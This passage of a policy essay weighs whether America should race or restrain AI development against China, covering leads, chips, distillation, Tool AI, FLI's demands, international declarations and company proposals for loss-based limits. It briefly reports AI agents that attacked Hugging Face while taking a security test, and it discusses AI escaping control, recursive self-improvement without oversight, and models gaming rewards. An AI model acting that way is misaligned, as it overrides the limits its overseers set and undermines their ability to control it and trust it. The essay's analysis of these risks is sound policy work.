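The difference became important that month, when the heads of several AI companies asked for a coordinated slowdown and Trump refused. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the competition with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in an opinion piece, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had thought he was offering to slow down only as far as the lead allowed, so the dispute was partly about how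 big the lead is and whether it is safe to use any of it.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the American lead in AI models in general at six to nine months. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. At Davos that month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the lead at about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that it was six to nine months. That was still a large change from a few years earlier. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that the three to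 five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier now had one Chinese competitor.

The lead may be shorter in hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House's Homeland Security and China committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in critical areas of national security, though five months is not much less. The more alarming difference between the models is that anyone can download Zhipu's, and the committees say that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

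This episode supports the objection. Anthropic held back a dangerous model, which protected the world for about five months, until a Chinese company gave away a comparable one.

None of these figures is very precise. They mostly compare public release dates, so they miss whatever companies on either side haven't released. A Chinese model can also match an American one on a test and still be worse at long, messy tasks. Leaderboard dates also reveal little about which areas of AI each country leads in. Bauschard asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country could be ahead in solving mathematical problems while the other has better robots and uses AI in more of its factories.

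### Chips and export controls

Supporters of staying ahead agree more about chips than about anything else. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that someone will probably build very powerful AI during those years. He compares selling China chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

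Developers need chips to train a model, run it for customers and test new ideas, and if AI does the research, more chips amount to more researchers. Bauschard cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently and the number of buildings is a rough guide to computing power.

A written answer in the record of a June 2025 hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025) cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in support of stricter export controls. Liang had said that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold each year, so a fourfold handicap would put a developer with the same number of chips about 10 to 12 months behind. But Liang was describing less efficient training methods and data,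 and he was speaking in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. His estimate shows the value of better methods, which export controls can do little to restrict. He also said, however, that the shortage of chips was a serious problem for his company.

The controls also have gaps. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Sebastian Mallaby and Chris McGuire discuss the limits of the controls in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The Trump administration has also loosened the controls, which makes more sense if winning means selling American technology than if it means lengthening the lead.

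Export controls are compatible with restraint, because a government could deny chips to China and still slow its own companies down. They are a poor argument for a crash programme, since they lengthen America's lead without speeding up its AI development.

### How long America could pause

How much of its lead a country loses by pausing depends on how fast its rival advances during the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that America leads by eight months and that Chinese developers advance at half their normal speed when they have no new American work to copy. If American companies paused, Chinese developers would need 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months to catch up, rather than the eight they would need at full speed.

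Few officials would want to wait until the lead was gone, so the last column below assumes that they start again when the lead falls to three months.

| American lead | Rival's speed | Months until parity | Months until the lead is three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Full | 8 | 5 |
| 8 months | Half | 16 | 10 |
| 18 months | Full | 18 | 15 |
| 18 months | Half | 36 | 30 |

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. If American companies and their rival both went at half speed, the rival would never catch up. Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead, is exactly right if the rival keeps going at full speed. In that case, an eight-month lead gives America eight extra months for safety, whether it takes them all at once or spreads them over several years. If the rival is slower, the same lead gives America more than eight months.

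The half-speed assumption is probably optimistic. A rival eight months behind has eight months of American work to copy, so it might not slow down until it caught up. American companies could prevent some of this copying by keeping their best models private. The example also leaves out the possibility that Chinese developers automate their own research during the pause, which might let them catch up much faster than either speed suggests.

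Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but his colleague Chhabra puts America's lead at six to nine months. By Amodei's rule, then, America can't safely gain that much time by slowing down unilaterally. It needs a longer lead or China's cooperation.

### Copying from American models

Copying is one reason the lead isn't longer. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. This doesn't require stealing the strong model's weights, and it costs much less than discovering the same abilities independently.

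In their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Homeland Security Committee conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They write that federal investigators found leading Chinese developers using networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers. According to the committees, American companies also help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

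Chhabra thinks America's lead could be around 18 months without distillation, instead of 6 to 9. If he is right, distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up by 9 to 12 months, cutting the lead America might have had by at least half.

This is the most useful fact in the dispute for opponents of racing. If the follower learns from the leader, America speeds up China's progress by going faster and would slow it somewhat by slowing down. Unlike most of their replies, this one answers the objection to unilateral restraint. It also weakens the case for a crash programme, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and give Chinese companies better models to copy within months.

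Supporters of staying ahead reply that America should stop the copying rather than slow its research. In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that America and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in export controls and prevented distillation. That would be a long enough buffer for Amodei's purposes.

It would be hard to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. A company that sells access to a model is selling its answers, and a determined customer can open new accounts as fast as the company closes them. American policy goals also conflict. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reports that Bessent told Congress Chinese companies distil closed American models and that America should develop more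 open-source AI in response. Open American models might win customers back from Chinese ones, but Chinese developers could also download them without needing a fraudulent account.

Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells access to closed models and competes with cheap Chinese ones, as the Chinese researcher Xiao Qian pointed out in the Global Times. Nobody outside the companies can easily check the 18-month estimate, which concerns what Chinese developers would have achieved if they had behaved differently. The House committees had access to classified briefings, so their finding that copying happens on a large scale is more credible than any figure for its effect. A developer that depends on copying should find it hard to overtake the leader, which is a reason to doubt that a short American delay would be disastrous.

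### Whether a lead in models is worth so much

Some critics reject the first premise, or at least the idea that a lead of a few months in AI models makes a country much more powerful. Bauschard points out that AI-driven drones still need factories. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* makes a similar point about organisations. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they had to redesign their jobs around supervising agents and, for a while, spend every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. An army or a whole economy would take far longer to adjust.

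If this is right, America would lose little by being eight months behind in models, and fairly little even by restraining itself unilaterally. The race would also be pointless for China.

Cyberattacks are the best counterexample because a better hacking model needs no new factories. Chhabra thinks that six to nine months with superior abilities "really matters" for national security. Amodei's other answer is that AI could improve itself so quickly that the leader pulls away before anyone else can adjust. But such an intelligence explosion would also make loss of control more likely, so anyone who cites it as a reason to value the lead has to account for that risk too.

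Bauschard thinks Amodei does something close to this, fearing that AI in general will escape human control but assuming that Chinese AI will obey the government that owns it. Amodei does mention both possibilities. He says Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. His claim about American companies is weak, because the worst accident so far happened at a leading American company, and he says in the same essay that similar but less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

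### Whether victory is worth anything without control

FLI's main reply is that it doesn't matter who wins if the winner can't control the AGI. This is a strong argument for mutual restraint, because nobody loses anything worth having by giving up an uncontrollable system. It is much weaker against the fear that China will build one anyway. The case for the US staying out of the race then depends on how much danger a second competitor adds, as in the earlier example of the American official.

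The objectors' best reply is that the risk depends on who builds the system. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A careful developer can make a disaster less likely, and its AI might help defend against systems that others build badly. This gives a country a reason to put its most careful developers in front, but not to hurry them, since hurrying would remove the advantage of their care.

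Some objectors add that AGI is inevitable. In Amodei's words, if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". Tegmark has often pointed to human cloning as a counterexample, since countries have avoided it even though scientists could probably have developed it by now. But cloning offers little money and no military advantage. It shows that governments can forgo a technology, but not that they will when they think a rival could use it to dominate them.

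Even if someone will eventually build AGI, an extra five years could be enough to learn how to control it. Inevitability is therefore a much weaker argument against delay than against a permanent ban.

### Whether America would spend its lead

A third reply is that America should stay ahead but use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and many opponents of an all-out race agree on this. It answers the objection to unilateral restraint within limits, because a country that slows by less than its lead is still in front. In the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead also lets the leader be safer, provided the rival doesn't become more hostile.

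Several American companies share the country's lead, and each is only a little ahead of the next. A company that slows down alone is more likely to lose its customers to another American company than to a Chinese one. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists what a joint slowdown would require. The companies would have to agree on what to limit, such as capabilities or the share of computing power they use to develop new models. Someone would have to check that they kept to the agreement, and the government would have to remove legal barriers to it and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, most of the risk remains. Some people also think the president could use antitrust law to prevent the companies from coordinating.

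In 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The White House has also moved slightly since Trump's refusal. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. However, evaluators can report that a company is going too fast without having the power to slow it down.

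A sceptic can fairly ask when anyone would decide to use the lead to slow down. While the lead is short, officials will say that slowing down is too dangerous for America. If it grows, they may credit their own speed and want more of it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both describe the lead as something to be used, but neither can make a president use it. The reply is sound advice, but it gives little reassurance that a government would follow it.

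### Whether China would slow down too

The second premise may also be false. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, dismissed as "complete BS" the claim that China won't slow down if America does. He could be right that progress at China's frontier would slow, if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American ones. But he is overconfident if he means that Beijing would choose to slow down, since in September 2026 Chinese officials had a chance to welcome a slowdown and didn't take it.

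The Chinese response to Amodei's essay shows how the objectors' policies can undermine one another. Amodei had asked for both cooperation with China and stricter controls on its chips. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. An American official would probably say much the same if the positions were reversed.

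But export controls don't rule out an agreement. They give China something to bargain for, and Anthropic argues that a longer lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects current relations with Washington and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also warns that methods of verifying a slowdown are at an early stage. This is the most serious problem for mutual restraint, because a government that can't check whether its rival has slowed down may have to assume it is slowing down alone.

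Some people who worry about China still think a slowdown is possible, and object mainly to slowing down alone. Hal Brands, a historian who generally favours a hard line on Beijing, wrote *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. His condition is that Washington gets serious about ensuring that China holds back too. According to eWeek, Amodei and Hassabis both said at Davos that they would accept a slower pace if Chinese companies agreed to one.

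Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion among Thomas Wright, Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, takes up this question. The answer depends heavily on what counts as losing. Chan has described China as competing in efficiency, robotics and number of users as well as in the most advanced models. A slowdown at the frontier would affect only part of that competition. American companies could keep making existing models cheaper, selling them abroad and using them in factories, where China has been concentrating its efforts.

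The two governments have begun to talk, but not about slowing down, and neither has committed to doing so. In November, Bessent described a dialogue in which they would share methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

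## What the opponents propose in place of racing

FLI's main alternative is for America to keep competing with China in AI, but to build Tool AI and not AGI. Tool AI means AI built for particular purposes and kept under human control. Tegmark mentioned this alternative only in the last sentence of his reply to the Commission, where he wrote that America should use Tool AI to strengthen its industry, science, education, health care and defence.

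Including defence makes the proposal more likely to win support in Washington but limits what it can achieve. The race to build the first AGI would end, but both countries could still build AI that flies drones or looks for submarines, so the arms competition would continue.

### Where a tool becomes an AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre distinguishes AGI from tools by three properties that he considers dangerous in combination: intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system strong in all three is an AGI, while one strong in only one or two can still be a tool. Under his proposal, a company could train a system strong in one property without asking permission. If the system was strong in two, the company would have to register it and show that it was safe before release. If it was strong in all three, the company would need government approval before training began.

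The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a report on a forum for about 80 people in the US Capitol, links loss of control to the same three properties. FLI co-hosted the forum and paid for the report, so this isn't independent support. The participants also pointed out that these properties are what make advanced AI valuable, which is awkward for Tool AI.

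Three examples show how well the boundary works.

| System | Intelligence | Generality | Autonomy | Tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | High | Very low | None | Yes |
| General chatbot | High | High | Low | Yes, until someone connects it to other software |
| Coding agent that works for days | High | Moderate | High | Doubtful |

The ideal Tool AI is a program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It does in minutes what could take a laboratory months, and it can't do anything else. But it is not harmless. Participants at the Capitol forum gave drug discovery as the standard example of research that can also help someone make a weapon. Aguirre's boundary is meant to prevent loss of control, so governments would need other rules against misuse.

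The chatbot is harder to classify because its low autonomy depends on how people use it. A model that answers a question and waits for the next one is a tool, but the same model becomes an agent, without further training, if a programmer gives it a web browser, a memory and an instruction to keep going until the job is done. A regulator who licensed the chatbot would therefore also have to control what customers attached to it, which is nearly impossible if the company has published the model's weights.

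The coding agent is the hardest case for Aguirre's three properties. It looks narrow because it only writes software, but software runs banks and power stations, and it also trains AI models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a fairly specialised security test, so a system can evidently do serious damage outside its laboratory without being able to do everything a person can. The same agent might also be a tool when it repairs an airline's booking system and part of recursive self-improvement when it improves the code that will train its successor. The job matters in this case, and none of the three properties measures it.

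The boundary is clear for systems at either extreme but unclear for those in between, which include most of the commercially important systems of 2026. Many laws work despite the same problem. But a law that treated coding agents as tools would allow much of what FLI fears, and one that banned them would be enormously expensive.

### Whether useful tools stay tools

The main objection to Tool AI is that it drifts towards AGI. Customers prefer one system that does many jobs to ten that do one each, and a system they don't have to watch. Suppose a coding agent takes 300 significant actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The customer then has to pay for ten hours of checking a day, more than a full working day, to supervise one agent. A competitor whose agent needs checking only once an hour will win the contract. After a few years of such contracts, somebody may have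 built an AGI without anyone having decided to.

Participants at the Capitol forum expected the dangerous abilities to arrive unevenly and piecemeal. If they were right, there may be no obvious moment to stop.

FLI proposes that governments make it expensive for companies to drift toward AI without a person in charge, and block that drift at certain points. In Aguirre's essay, companies would face the strictest liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and much lighter liability for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. A company would then have a financial reason to keep a person in charge, which would offset the cost of that person's time.

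Aguirre also proposed limiting each training run to 10²⁷ operations. The national project that Berg and Ho considered possible by the end of 2027 would use about 200 times as many, so the limit would rule out an AGI Manhattan Project whatever its managers called their system. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to define, but it goes out of date. If, for example, better methods tripled what developers could get from the same computing power each year, after three years a run at the limit would match one 27 times larger today.

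The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* asked the Trump administration for a moratorium on AI systems with the potential to escape human control, including any that could improve or copy themselves. The moratorium would apply to a coding agent once it could do either. The White House did not adopt the proposal.

These measures are a reasonable answer to commercial drift but a weaker one to drift inside governments. An army wants autonomy even more than a company does, particularly where an enemy can jam its communications, and nobody can easily sue a state over a secret programme. FLI therefore still needs the two governments to restrain themselves.

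### How two rivals could stop without trusting each other

Tegmark's plan relies on self-interest. The US and Chinese governments would each first restrain their own companies for their own benefit, which doesn't require them to trust each other. They would then agree on common standards.

In its advice to the Trump administration, the Future of Life Institute presented its proposed moratorium as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an AI or to a rival authority.

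Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent. America, Europe and Japan each regulated drugs to protect their own patients, and began harmonising the tests they required of companies only in 1990. A bad drug, however, mostly harms people in the country that approved it. Self-interest gives countries a reason to regulate AI too, but even a country with perfect rules could be harmed by an AGI that escaped elsewhere.

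The plan runs into trouble if only one government believes in the danger. If that government is Washington, American companies stop short of AGI while Chinese companies continue, and the second stage never begins because Beijing sees no need for an agreement. America then has until its lead runs out, probably in less than a year, to persuade Beijing of the danger. After that, it must either resume work on AGI or let China get there first. It could gain time with export controls, and some would also threaten sabotage, but both would make Beijing more suspicious of American motives.

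If Beijing alone believed in the danger, it would have even less influence. China can't deny America chips, and a warning from the country that is behind looks like a trick to slow the leader. Chinese commentators said much the same about Amodei's warning, which came from the country that is ahead.

In the trust dilemma, even two governments that both believe in the danger might race if neither knew what the other thought. FLI's plan therefore depends on shared evidence more than FLI acknowledges. The Hugging Face attack probably helped the plan more than any essay, because officials in both capitals could read about the same event. The attack is also a good reason for the two countries to tell each other about accidents, even if they agree on nothing else.

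Another approach is to negotiate the deal first. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (July 2025) argued to Trump's supporters that a president who likes direct negotiation and sees himself as a peacemaker should prevent a superintelligence race with China. With this approach, neither country has to go first. But both would be more tempted to cheat if they made a deal before either government had accepted the danger for its own reasons.

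Either way, each country would eventually have to check that nobody in the other was training a model above an agreed size, that the chips in known data centres were being used as their owners claimed, and that companies weren't using AI to build its own successors faster than agreed. Each of these is harder to check than the last. The largest data centres are difficult to hide, but from outside, a data centre looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Using AI to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, would look like ordinary office work, so inspectors would have to be inside the company, with access to its unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the joint slowdown that Anthropic has discussed as an extremely complex process of arms control.

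### FLI's demands of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, at the end of a week in which AI had dominated the UN General Assembly, FLI published four demands that it wanted every country to meet at once (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The demands differ greatly in whom they can reach.

| Demand | Developers at home | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|
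| Licences before development and before release, for which companies must guarantee that a system is controllable and safe | Both licences bind them | Only the release licence, and only if they want to sell in the country |
| Liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm | Courts can enforce it | Only companies with assets there and executives who travel there |
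| A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | Inspectors can enforce it | No effect |
| Exclusion from the market of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements | Binds them | Binds them, if they need the market |

The word "guarantee" makes the licensing demand much stricter than it first appears. Anthropic's evidence did not satisfy METR's reviewers even about mid-2026 models, so no company could honestly guarantee the safety of a more powerful model it hadn't yet built. For now, the demand amounts to a ban on the most advanced systems, which is presumably what FLI intends. In practice, a regulator under political pressure might accept less than a guarantee, and the licence would then be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

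Criminal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also give them a reason to conceal accidents when governments most need to hear about them. The threat of prison would be useful only alongside mandatory reporting of security incidents and a whistleblower programme, both of which FLI included in its earlier advice to the White House.

Of the opponents' demands, the halt to recursive self-improvement bears most directly on the race. It is also the most clearly domestic, because the work happens inside a company and nothing crosses a border where a foreign official could stop it. If only America adopted the halt, American companies would lose AI's help with research while Chinese companies kept it.

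That leaves market exclusion as the main tool against foreign developers. It is weak between the US and China because the two countries have already separated much of their AI business. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Chinese companies would lose some cloud customers under an American ban, but the models they have already released for download would remain available. Washington could forbid American businesses to use these models, which would protect those businesses but wouldn't slow AI development in China.

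Exclusion would work much better for countries other than the United States and China. Finland can't halt AI development in California, but the European Union could bar American companies that don't meet its safety requirements from a market of some 450 million people. Aguirre's demands would therefore probably restrain the United States, which leads the race, more than China. That is a problem for anyone who worries about China, but less of one for people who believe, as FLI does, that the leader is currently the main source of danger.

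### What governments have agreed to

Three days before Aguirre's statement, a group led by Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. FLI counted them as 22 countries.

The signatories declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they wanted UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

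The declaration doesn't commit anyone to anything. The signatories could have required testing in their own countries but did not promise to, and they agreed only to explore creating an institution. They also didn't ask for a halt to any kind of research, whereas FLI did. The declaration's main weakness as an answer to the race is that neither the US nor China signed it, as Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

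Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he wouldn't stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

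This clearly rejected the institution that Finland and Norway wanted. It did less damage to Tegmark's plan, which starts with national rules and needs no UN regulator. Trump objects to foreigners controlling American companies, but he may be willing to control them himself. Roytburg reported that after Amodei's essay on slowing down, Trump boasted of the "criminal and regulatory power" his administration already had over AI companies. However, he was threatening the companies, not promising to make them careful.

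Some of the governments then went further without him. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The governments included Britain, France, Japan and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

The developers that signed in Paris promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise matters because many of the worst dangers would arise before a company released anything. Governments promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and all the signatories will consider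 whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. Nobody agreed to limit capability, and there is no stated penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Still, two of the leading American developers have now promised several foreign governments that they can switch their models off, and a journalist or regulator can ask them to prove it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed to

Only the US and Chinese governments can end the race by agreement, and their talks have progressed in small steps. In late September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

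Trump's use of "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general causes confusion, because researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability. The two leaders discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen on 19 November but didn't discuss a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A future agreement on superintelligence could therefore cover anything from chatbots to hypothetical machines.

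Reports differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed to "joint guardrails" or "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, and neither phrase came with a list of guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering of Pacific leaders, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. These positions are closer than they sound, since two countries can coordinate without a global regulator.

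The most specific reported result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent described it on his return and counted it among the summit's achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a hundred with one click. The agreement also concerns weapons, so it would not stop either country from building an AGI in a civilian laboratory.

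Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved afterwards.

So far, both countries have committed only to talking and, if Bessent's account is right, to a principle about weapons. The safety channel could still be the most useful of these results for Tegmark's plan. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control next year and Beijing told Washington what had happened, both governments would have the same evidence about the danger, as the plan's first stage requires.

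### What the companies have proposed

In late November and early December, the two leading American developers began to discuss limits of their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started by publishing previously secret company data on how well OpenAI's models predict text.

The measure is called perplexity. Before reading each next word of a text (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), a model assigns a probability to every possibility. If the model typically gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

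loss = ln(perplexity)

A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 to a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity and loss both fall as models get better.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring what its AI does. A limit on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, has an important advantage over Aguirre's limit on computing power. When developers find better methods, a model trained on the same chips gets a better score, so the perplexity limit doesn't go out of date in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who preferred perplexity to computing power for roughly this reason, though he wasn't sure it was exactly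 the right measure.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into a public proposal on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and assumed that superintelligence would come. Their proposal differs from Tool AI in that it would continue past AGI in stages, whereas FLI would stop short of AGI.

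In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that evolves may end up wherever the companies have got to. But the proposal could stop companies for a long time if they had to show that their safeguards worked before each step, and whether it did would depend on who judged the safeguards.

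Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit by itself:

- It misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
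- It is easy to game. A company could, for instance, leave out of its training data the kind of text that the test used, and so make a strong model look weak.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where they could improve their models without affecting the score.

The third problem is the most serious, because a limit on loss alone could shift effort into the stage of training where systems learn to game their rewards.

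Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". That qualification would allow a company to let AI do nearly all of its research as long as people were watching, and it doesn't specify how closely. FLI wants to halt recursive self-improvement altogether.

The exchange was a small example of how restraint might spread between rivals. OpenAI gave up a secret, which put it at some disadvantage, and its main competitor did the same within two weeks. But publishing a curve is much easier than obeying a limit. The companies still have to choose the number and the milestone, and decide what happens to anyone who exceeds the limit. They would also need Google, Meta and the Chinese developers to join.

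The Chinese developers might be easier to check than one would expect. When a company publishes a model's weights from before reinforcement learning, anyone can measure the model's perplexity on any text, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. But outsiders could only run this check after the release, when a model that broke the limit would already be on thousands of computers.
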